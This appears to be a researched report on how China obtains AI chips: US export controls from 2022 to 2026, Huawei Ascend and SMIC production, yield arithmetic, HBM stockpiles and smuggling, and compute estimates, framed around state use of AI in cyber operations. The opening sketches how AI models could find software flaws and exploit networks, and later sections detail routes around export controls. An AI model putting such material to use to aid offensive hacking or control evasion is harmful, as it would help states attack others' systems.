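# State-backed chip supply and AI training infrastructure in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and its use in cyber conflict

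## What a state needs to build and run AI for cyber operations

An offensive cyber operation is an attempt to enter someone else's computers or networks without permission to steal information, damage systems or prepare for later damage. Governments have run such operations for decades with skilled people and ordinary computers. AI models that read and write code can now do part of this work, such as searching software for flaws, writing programs that exploit them, and finding a way through a network after the first break-in. To use AI this way, a government needs a model, enough specialised chips to run it, and staff who can adapt it to their targets. Chips are the main obstacle for China, Russia, North Korea and Iran because American companies design the best ones, a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them, and the United States restricts their sale to all four countries.

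The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes AI as a stack in which each layer depends on the one below. Manufacturing equipment makes chips, chips train and run models, and models power the applications people use. A state can start at any layer, and its starting point determines how much hardware it needs. Making chips takes a whole industry, and training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together, but running a model that someone else has published can take just one server.

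### The parts of an AI chip

An AI chip, or accelerator, is usually a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, divides the package into logic and memory. The logic die does the arithmetic. Its speed depends on how many arithmetic units the designer fits onto it, how fast they run, and how steadily the rest of the package feeds them data. A newer process node (a generation of manufacturing technology, such as 7 nm or 5 nm) packs transistors more densely, which leaves room for more units. Designers have limited scope to add units by enlarging the die, because a die can't exceed about 850 square millimetres and a larger one is more likely to contain a defect, which lowers the yield (the share of dies that work).

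AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of a computer. The stacks sit beside the logic die, and thousands of tiny wires connect them to it through an interposer, a base layer that is usually silicon with dense copper wiring. This short connection carries far more data than a processor can draw from memory modules elsewhere on a circuit board. Assembling these parts is called packaging. Since a single die cannot exceed a certain size, packaging has become one of the main ways to make an accelerator faster. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in one device.

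A country that wants to make its own accelerators therefore has to master three different kinds of manufacturing, and weakness in one limits the others. For example, Epoch AI expects the 2026 output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to be less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the tightest constraint.

### Joining chips into a cluster

No single chip can train a large model in a reasonable time, so engineers divide the model and its training data among many chips. Each chip works on its share, and then they all exchange results before the next step begins. Very fast links connect a limited number of chips, such as the 72 in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, so that software can treat them almost as one machine. A slower network connects these groups.

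Large clusters lose efficiency when their chips exchange results. Epoch AI notes that training a frontier (leading-edge) model requires tens of thousands of chips, and that at this scale the arithmetic units are idle part of the time while they wait for data. Good chips with poor networking may do only as much work as a much smaller number of well-connected chips. The first American chip controls therefore limited how fast a chip could communicate as well as how fast it could calculate.

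### Training, post-training and inference

Training builds a model from data. It is the hardest of the three jobs to do with scattered or second-rate hardware, because all the chips work on one problem at once for weeks or months. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could take millions by 2030. It concludes that a country's total number of chips matters less than whether it can concentrate enough of them in one laboratory. That conclusion is sound for a country trying to match the best American models, as long as models keep growing, but a hacking unit may not need to match them.

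Post-training adapts an already trained model to particular tasks. For cyber work, developers might show it worked examples of software flaws, or let it attempt break-ins on a cyber range (a simulated network for practice) and reward the attempts that succeed. A single server can be enough to adjust a small model with a few thousand examples, while a long programme of trial and error with a large model needs a large cluster. Much of the trial and error consists of running the model to produce attempts, which is easier to spread over separate machines than the original training.

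Inference is the running of the finished model, and it has two stages that strain a chip in different ways. In the first, prefill, the model takes in the whole prompt at once, which is heavy on arithmetic. In the second, decode, it produces its answer piece by piece, and for each piece the chip must read the model's parameters out of memory again. Take a model whose parameters fill 100 gigabytes and all take part in every step, on a chip that moves 4 terabytes a second, the bandwidth Epoch AI gives for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. The chip can read the model 40 times a second. It can therefore give a single user at most about 40 word-pieces a second, however fast its arithmetic. (Serving many users together shares each reading among them, and arithmetic starts to count again.)

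Inference can also be split among servers in different cities, each working on a different target, with no fast link between them. A state that downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run, skips training and needs hardware only for inference. It gets only what the developer chose to publish, but it can start with a few servers and add more as it runs more operations at once. A chip shortage therefore mainly limits a state's ability to train its own frontier model and, to a lesser extent, the scale of its operations, but it does little to stop a small team from using AI.

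### Counting compute in H100-equivalents

Analysts who add up a country's chips need a common unit, since an accelerator from 2020 and one from 2026 differ many times over in speed. The usual choice is the H100-equivalent (H100e), after the Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. To get it, one divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips:

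H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of the H100)

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt to count the country's chips by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, rates Nvidia's older A100 at about 0.3 of an H100 and its Blackwell-generation B200 at about 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950DT at roughly half an H100.

Counting in H100e understates how useful the H20 is for running finished models. Nvidia designed the H20 for China under rules that capped arithmetic power, so it has only about 15% as much as the H200, its contemporary, though its memory bandwidth is outsized. A hundred thousand H20s therefore count as about 15,000 H100e. Yet ChinaTalk judges the H20 arguably better than the H100 at serving a finished model. During the decode stage, the chip spends its time reading memory, so the H20's limited arithmetic power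 slows it little.

H100e probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips because it ignores software. Epoch AI thinks the Ascend line achieves less in practice than its rating implies, because Huawei's programming tools are far less mature than Nvidia's. So a national total in H100e is a fair first guide to training capacity but a poor guide to inference capacity. AI agents that look for ways into networks are an inference workload, so a stock with many H20s is more useful for running them than its H100e total suggests.

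### American export controls, 2022 to 2026

Export controls require a licence to send listed goods or services to certain countries or users. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the main US controls on chips. It also keeps the Entity List, which names individual organisations that can receive controlled goods only under a licence.

In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded set limits on both arithmetic and communication speed, including the A100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had roughly the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100 but slower communication. In October 2023 BIS restricted these chips too, by setting a far stricter limit on arithmetic speed. The same round covered more types of chipmaking equipment and extended the equipment licence requirement from China and Macau to 21 other countries under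 an American arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Russia, North Korea and Iran are all under such an embargo. Since November 2023 foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies have also needed licences for advanced chips, a requirement BIS restated in guidance of May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

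US policy then began to shift back and forth. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Washington also halted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

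On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this a formal rule on 15 January 2026. Officials would review applications to export the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming refusal. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions. Among other things, an exporter must show that the computing power it sends to China and Macau is no more than half of what it ships to US customers for use in the United States, and must confirm that no military or military-intelligence user will receive the chips. A 25% tariff also took effect on 15 January. *US Commerce Department Revises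 License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the chips would presumably incur it when they entered the United States for the laboratory tests that the new policy requires.

Beijing has since restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology. Then, on 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive told investors that the company no longer shipped licensed chips of that generation to China. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Two days later, a new BIS rule extended the controls to data centres abroad that rent out significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil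 and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned users, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

Congress may tighten export controls further. The House's final version of the annual defence bill includes three export-control bills, but it had not passed when The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) appeared on 9 December. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, is meant to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

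Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter control, which is right over four years, but the controls have been hard to plan around over shorter periods. A Chinese company that relied on American licences from the spring of 2025 would have lost access to the H20, regained it, gained access to the H200 and then seen shipments stop.

### Parallel supply, and whose adversary

A supply route is parallel if it works without the permission of the United States and its allies. China gets its computing power by making chips at home, buying foreign chips legally, smuggling them in, and renting remote access to chips in other countries. By ChinaTalk's count, the two largest sources are renting and domestic production.

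The routes fit the definition to different degrees. Smuggling fits it fully and certainly happens. Associated Press' *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia's chips have been improperly diverted* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded before a Senate committee that smugglers had probably obtained the company's chips. Legal purchase does not fit because it depends on Washington's continued permission, though buyers keep the chips already delivered. Renting was for years a gap in the rules, which covered where chips went but did little to control who used them remotely.

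Domestic production matters most in the long run, but it is the hardest route to classify because the Chinese factories that make the chips still depend on foreign equipment. The House Select Committee argues that China could not field a competitive AI industry without Western supply, in which it includes smuggled goods, rented chips and capabilities copied from American models. The committee is campaigning for stricter controls, and its case rests mainly on this dependence. Even so, China appears to be moving toward a "parallel" system and has not yet completed one.

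"Adversary" likewise reflects only the view of Washington and allied capitals. ChinaTalk calls China "our adversary" in an article meant to inform American policymakers. Beijing calls the same effort self-reliance. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for a system of AI hardware and software that China fully controls, and from his point of view the chronology above is a good argument for one. Chinese officials present the controls as the aggressive act. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that reaction in July, after American legislators moved to put the three bills into the defence bill.

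State users of this computing power in China include the armed forces, known as the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service. The PLA has had a separate Cyberspace Force for network operations since 2024. The ministry spies on foreign governments and companies through their networks and through human agents. Both use private contractors that sell them hacking tools, data or whole operations. The H200 licence conditions describe the users they exclude as military or military-intelligence, and a private contractor does not, on its face, fit either description.

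## How China makes its own AI chips

Four kinds of company make a Chinese AI chip. A designer draws up the circuits, a foundry prints the logic dies on silicon wafers, a memory maker supplies the memory stacks that sit beside them, and a packaging firm joins the parts. China has companies of all four kinds, and Huawei alone will probably get about 1.5 million AI chips from them in 2026. Huawei could sell more, but it is limited mainly by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese factories are only starting to make HBM, and since the end of 2024 American rules have barred foreign suppliers from selling the more advanced kinds to China.

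### Design

Huawei's Ascend line has the largest share of the Chinese market among domestic AI chips. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, joins two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each to 128 gigabytes of HBM. The Ascend 950, its main product for 2026, has two smaller dies of about 400 square millimetres each and comes in two versions with different memory. The 950PR went into mass production early in the year. Its memory moves 1.6 terabytes a second, half the rate of the 910C, and Epoch AI thinks it is close to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones and laptops. The 950DT, which Huawei promised for the fourth quarter, has memory that moves 4 terabytes a second.

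Huawei is matching its chips' memory to the two stages of inference, prefill (processing the prompt) and decode (generating the answer). In decode, a 950PR can generate only about 40% as many tokens per second for a single user as a 950DT. The 950PR's slower memory matters much less in prefill, so Huawei can sell it for that stage and keep scarce HBM for the chips that need it.

Cambricon, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips. ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, buys from several of them. Iluvatar CoreX has doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips, partly by supplying chips it had reserved for itself, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, count fifteen companies competing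 for manufacturing capacity at a single foundry, SMIC, and regard that capacity as a more immediate constraint than design skill.

### Printing the logic dies

That foundry is SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. It prints circuits by lithography, shining light through a patterned mask onto a coated wafer, layer after layer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Export controls keep these machines out of China.

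SMIC therefore uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Its better machines are immersion models, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Even these cannot draw the smallest features of a 7 nm-class chip in one exposure, so SMIC splits the pattern for a layer among several masks and exposes the wafer once for each, a technique called multipatterning. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment.

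SMIC's densest process in volume production is N+3, the third generation of its 7 nm class. Epoch AI puts its density at about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half that of the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips. (TSMC is the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of the world's leading chips.) Analysts who took apart a Huawei phone found an N+3 processor, the Kirin 9030. *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* (Li and Yang, 2026) reports that some of the chip's metal wiring is more tightly spaced than the wiring on Intel's 18A, a much newer process. SMIC evidently achieved this spacing through multipatterning. But the chip is still well behind foreign rivals in efficiency, according to *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026).

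SMIC's next process, N+4, should be only about 20% denser. Epoch AI does not expect the company to get past the equivalent of 5 nm this decade.

### Yield

Tiny defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, and one in the wrong place can ruin a die. A simple formula gives the share of dies that escape:

Y = exp(−D × A)

Here Y is the yield, D is the number of defects per square centimetre, and A is the die's area in square centimetres. Yield falls exponentially as D × A, the average number of defects per die, rises.

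If D is 0.3 defects per square centimetre, an Ascend 910C die, which covers 6.65 square centimetres, has two defects on average, and about 14% of the dies work. An Ascend 950 die covers 4 square centimetres and averages 1.2 defects, so about 30% work. A standard 300-millimetre wafer also fits more of the smaller dies, roughly 140 compared with 80. That leaves about 43 good dies for the 950 and 11 for the 910C. Each chip needs two dies, so one wafer yields about twenty-one 950s or five 910Cs. The 950 has about two thirds of the 910C's arithmetic power, so the smaller design gets around two and a half times as much computing power from each wafer.

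The figure of 0.3 is an assumption, though a reasonable one. Epoch AI works through a similar example with an older Kirin phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those dies work, D is about 0.26, and the yields for the two Ascend dies become 18% and 35%. On a mature process with a D of 0.1 they would be 51% and 67%, and Huawei would have much less to gain from shrinking its dies. (The formula is also a little harsh, because designers can sometimes save a flawed die by switching off the broken part.)

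Huawei's 950 is weaker than its earlier 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies because it now has to rely on SMIC, where large dies are expensive. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a late 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire says the drop in performance may be a sign that SMIC was struggling to make strong AI chips at scale. He adds that TSMC may have made most or even all of the earlier chips. Both explanations could be true, and both make the 950 a better guide than the 910C to what Chinese factories can do on their own.

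### The dies that came from Taiwan

American rules forbid Chinese companies to have advanced AI chips made at foreign foundries. Huawei got around them by ordering from TSMC through front companies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, counts more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that TSMC made before the arrangement was discovered. Epoch AI identifies Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, as one of the intermediaries and values the wafers bought through it in 2024 at about $500 million. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found that it contained TSMC logic dies.

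Each 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million dies are enough for at most 1.45 million chips. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that Huawei would use up this reserve within nine months, and that SMIC could take over die production by then. They estimated SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and better at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the estimate conservative.

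SMIC appears to have enough advanced capacity to make Huawei's AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which need 2.14 million good dies. At 43 good dies per wafer, Huawei would need about 4,000 wafers a month. Even with 0.5 defects per square centimetre, it would need about 9,000, which is under a sixth of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity. Liang and Li's fifteen chipmakers may well still be short of wafers, because they share SMIC with each other and with Huawei's phone business. A small designer with low priority at SMIC can run short of logic dies even when Huawei has enough of them and is short of memory instead.

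SMIC's 2026 results show strong demand but provide little information about AI chips. Its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). Third-quarter revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, 90.8% of it from China, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times. SMIC's co-chief executive credited AI-related orders, but his examples were power, specialty-memory and controller chips, which are simpler than accelerators.

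Huawei is also building its own chip factories. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Patel and colleagues cite reporting that a group of plants, which they believe Huawei owns and runs, could outproduce SMIC by 2026. That forecast is quite uncertain because the plants were still under construction when it was made. If it proves right, smaller chip designers will gain most, because Huawei would leave more of SMIC's capacity to them.

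### Foreign tools and Chinese replacements

SMIC built its 7 nm-class lines largely with foreign machines, some of which China can still buy. In September 2025, export rules allowed ASML to sell China the NXT:1980, a DUV machine capable of 7 nm-class work, even for certain SMIC plants. Patel and colleagues attribute much of China's progress to such gaps in the rules. The United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch toolmakers from its own equipment rules and relies on their governments to issue matching ones. Those rules often arrive six months late, or never, and Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of tools. Japan and the Netherlands also had no matching rules on re-export, so tools could still reach China through other countries.

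Stockpiled machines wear out, however, and need parts and servicing. Chinese toolmakers have become strong in etching, which removes material from the wafer, and in deposition, which adds it. They are much further behind in lithography. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five DUV machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

Those five are still an advance. China had only prototypes of immersion DUV machines until 2026, when production for limited commercial use began around July, according to Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. Huawei is paying for part of this work and pressing SMIC to adopt the results. But the leading Chinese machine still depends on Europe for its most difficult part, the lenses. They are made by Zeiss, a German company that sells them only to ASML, according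 to a Financial Times investigation described by Stanciuc (2026) in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*.

Chinese EUV lithography is further off. Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing its own, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). A prototype exists but had made no chips as of August. Later in October, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source it described as 90% Chinese. It produces 15 watts, while the sources in ASML's machines produce several hundred. A dimmer source takes longer to expose each wafer, so a factory using this one would make very few chips. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production, and a light source is only one part of the machine. Jo (2026),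 in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, is similarly sceptical. Epoch AI's guess that Chinese EUV will come after 2030 fits these reports.

### Memory

To make HBM, a factory thins ordinary memory dies, cuts vertical channels through them, fills the channels with copper and stacks the dies. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the business. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has about 10% of world revenue from ordinary memory, but it started stacking dies later than those three companies.

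Huawei avoided this problem for two years by stockpiling HBM. The United States announced controls on advanced HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December, but the industry had expected them for months. By Patel and colleagues' count, Samsung alone sent China 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them in the weeks between announcement and enforcement. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million.

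Epoch AI estimates that at the start of 2026 Huawei had enough of this hoard left to make 430,000 more 910Cs. By its estimate, Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, and by the end of 2025 had made about 300,000 older 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Packaging ruins one chip in five, so these used about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after the same losses, and memory smuggled in during 2025 left enough of the hoard unused for another 150,000. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use all of it by the end of 2026. After that, the supply of HBM will depend on what Chinese factories make and what smugglers bring in.

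CXMT is not yet ready to fill the gap. It has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, as The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported. Only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E chips are usable, against about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests the chips performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) gave these figures at the end of October, citing two people familiar with the matter, one of whom expected limited production within two months. A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume.

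Huawei brands the memory in its Ascend 950PR as HiBL and the memory in its 950DT as HiZQ, but has not disclosed who manufactures either. It also plans to present an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the chips that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). The added pins could increase bandwidth if the stacks can be manufactured.

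Rising prices are the clearest sign of the shortage for now. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. The price of the 910C had risen from about 90,000 yuan in January to more than 110,000. Reuters attributed the increases to the cost of HBM, which Chinese chipmakers were buying on the grey market at several times the price paid elsewhere. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT. At that price, Nvidia's B300 offers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and at $37,000 it offers more than six times as much.

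Huawei may have to rely on foreign memory for its next chip too. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises an article in The Information which reported that Huawei has told some customers the Ascend 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix HBM, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. A broker in Shenzhen said a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit means one stack, the four stacks in the smaller version of the 950DT would cost about $16,000 at that price. These accounts come mostly from anonymous dealers and don't include volumes. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the rules.

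Export controls on equipment are looser for memory chips than for logic chips. CXMT was not on the Entity List when Patel and colleagues wrote, and it had stockpiled tools in 2024 because it expected to be added. The controls cover the machines that bond memory stacks most precisely, but older machines can do the work more slowly. CXMT can turn to Japanese suppliers for the tools that make the vertical channels. Its main difficulty is learning to run the process well, which companies usually manage to do.

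### Packaging

Packaging is the step where China needs the least help. For decades, foreign chip companies have sent their chips to China for assembly, and firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have grown large on that business. They are now adding capacity to stack CXMT's memory as well.

Some chips still fail during packaging, and Epoch AI assumes that one in five are lost this way. These failures are expensive because each one also wastes working logic dies and scarce HBM. Losses could grow as packages get larger. Huawei cannot make much denser dies, so it plans to put more silicon into each package, and every added piece must be joined correctly for the package to work.

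### Counting the output of 2026

Epoch AI based its estimate for 2026 on memory supply. It worked out how many Ascend chips each source of memory could support, and matched each source to the chip that could use it. For example, the stockpiled HBM is an older type that does not suit the 950DT, so it goes into more 910Cs.

| Source of memory | Chip | Units | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably from CXMT | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
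| HBM left from the foreign stockpile | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

In the last column, each Ascend 950 counts as half an H100, and the 910C accounts for the rest of Epoch AI's total, at about 0.8 of an H100 per chip. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for the year come to about 23 million H100e. Huawei's output is therefore a little under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range.

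The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The report only partly confirms the total, because half of the total also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, for 750,000 950PRs. The smuggling figure is the weakest, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. Epoch AI looked at unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, assumed that they came from illicit HBM, and converted the money into memory at $15 a gigabyte. If the sellers charged more, the same revenue would mean fewer chips.

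The autumn news also casts doubt on the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. The supplier was still preparing for limited production of HBM3E in late October, so it would have had trouble supplying enough memory for that many chips by December unless it had already made a lot of the older HBM3. Without those chips, Huawei would finish the year with about 1.26 million Ascends, equivalent to 760,000 H100e, or 3.3% of Nvidia's output. The percentage barely changes because most of Huawei's 2026 output does not depend on Chinese HBM.

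### Where the estimates differ

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production in 2025 varied widely. The US Commerce Department put it at 200,000 chips, and people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000, close to Epoch AI's later figure of 800,000. The large reserve of TSMC dies explains much of the difference, since an analyst who counted only what SMIC could make would have got a much lower number than one who knew of the reserve and the memory to go with it.

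McGuire used 400,000 as the middle case for 2025 and 800,000 as an aggressive case, and described the higher figure as double the highest public estimate. But SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, which is close to the number SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make in 2026 using only Chinese HBM.

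For 2026 the disagreement is mostly about memory:

| Estimate | Ascend chips in 2026 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 250,000 to 300,000 | Chinese HBM only; the foreign stock runs out by the end of 2025 |
| CFR, middle case | 1 million | Growth from 400,000 in 2025 |
| CFR, high case | 2 million | Growth from 800,000 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Adds slower memory, leftover stock and smuggling |

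Epoch AI's total is five times higher than SemiAnalysis's forecast, mainly because it includes 750,000 chips with no HBM. Its figure for chips with Chinese HBM, 240,000, is close to that forecast. SemiAnalysis had considered alternatives to HBM and dismissed them as unsuitable for leading language models and for serving them on a large scale. Huawei has since sold the 950PR, which uses such memory, for prefill, so Epoch AI is right to count these chips. But they do less than their H100e rating implies in any job that needs fast memory.

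The estimate that Huawei produces a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia is much firmer than any count of Huawei's chips, because the studies agree on it much more closely. McGuire's middle case puts the figure below 3% in 2026, and the high case puts it at 4% to 5%. McGuire argues that China's small output is a reason to keep the controls, and chose assumptions generous to Huawei to make the point harder to dispute. Epoch AI got a similar figure by a different method.

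### From a memory shortage to a performance gap

Huawei could raise its output in 2026 simply by getting more HBM, since SMIC can print the dies. By 2028 extra memory will help it less. Epoch AI shows why by splitting the gap between the two companies into two factors, on the assumption that Huawei has only Chinese HBM:

gap in computing power = gap in usable memory × gap in computing power per gigabyte

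In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which makes a total gap of nearly 200 times. In 2028 the gap is about 100 times. Nvidia's lead in memory falls to 11 times because CXMT uses more of its wafers for HBM and wastes fewer of them, but Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte rises to 9 times because its chips improve faster than Huawei's. Memory therefore accounts for most of the gap in 2026 but only slightly more than half in 2028.

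Huawei could put more arithmetic beside each gigabyte. That would take more logic dies per chip, and SMIC's capacity might then become the limit.

Even large-scale smuggling would not close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supplied to it, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's that year. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, domestic growth would let Huawei make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, which is 12% to 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. That would be fourteen to twenty times Huawei's 2026 output, and a state that wants computing power for its own purposes may care more about the amount than the share.

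Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which matters more for running finished models. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would ship bandwidth equal to 1.4% of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

### Huawei's roadmap

Huawei publishes the planned performance and release dates of its chips but not how many it will make, so its roadmap can be used to estimate quality but not output. The company plans to double arithmetic performance with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028. Since N+4 is only 20% denser than N+3, most of this fourfold gain has to come from larger dies and packages. If Huawei succeeds, the 970 will come close to Nvidia's B200, which dates from late 2024.

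At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei split the 960 into two chips, brought the training version forward by three quarters and added a chip for 2029. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that it also admitted it could not make enough to meet demand. The shortage has led it to limit sales abroad, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters. Launching a new chip earlier does not ease the shortage if it needs the same scarce memory. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) lists in-house memory among Huawei's answers, along with linking Ascends into large systems and a method of stacking logic that Huawei calls LogicFolding.

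LogicFolding is Huawei's attempt to fit more transistors into a given area without better lithography. Huawei splits a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face, joining their copper pads directly. It is starting with phone chips, and reports that the first, in 2026, has 54% more transistors for its area and uses 41% less power. The first Ascend to use the method is due in 2030.

The wait is due to yield, because both dies in a stack have to work. The stack's yield is therefore the square of a single die's yield, before any losses in bonding. If a small phone die has a 70% yield, about half of the stacks work. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimetre AI die has a 12% yield, and only about 1% of the stacks would work. Testing dies before bonding can avoid some of that waste, when the process allows it. A large AI chip also gives off hundreds of watts of heat, which is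 hard to remove from a stack.

Huawei can buy most of the machines it needs to stack chips. Export controls do not cover the tools that align and bond two layers, and European companies make many of these tools. At Besi, a leading Dutch supplier of bonding machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Controls do cover some of the tools for making vertical copper connections, and Huawei will need more of these connections if it goes beyond two layers. Nvidia plans to ship stacked chips in 2028, using a TSMC process a little over twice as dense as the one SMIC runs today.

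## Foreign chips bought legally or smuggled

Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's, so Chinese companies have kept buying American chips whenever the rules allowed it, and smugglers have supplied some of them at other times. Analysts can count the legal purchases fairly well from the sellers' accounts, but for smuggling they have only court papers, press reports and market listings. The best estimates suggest that by the end of 2025 smuggled chips had given China about as much computing power as legal imports had, or somewhat more, but the true figure could be less than half or more than double the central estimate.

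### Legal purchases up to 2025

Nearly all the foreign AI chips that China bought legally came from Nvidia. ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's sales data to add up the purchases by model, and estimates a total of about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. Its A100 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and China's share is a guess. The later models are easier to count because Nvidia made them specially for China.

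| Chip | Period of sale | Units | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
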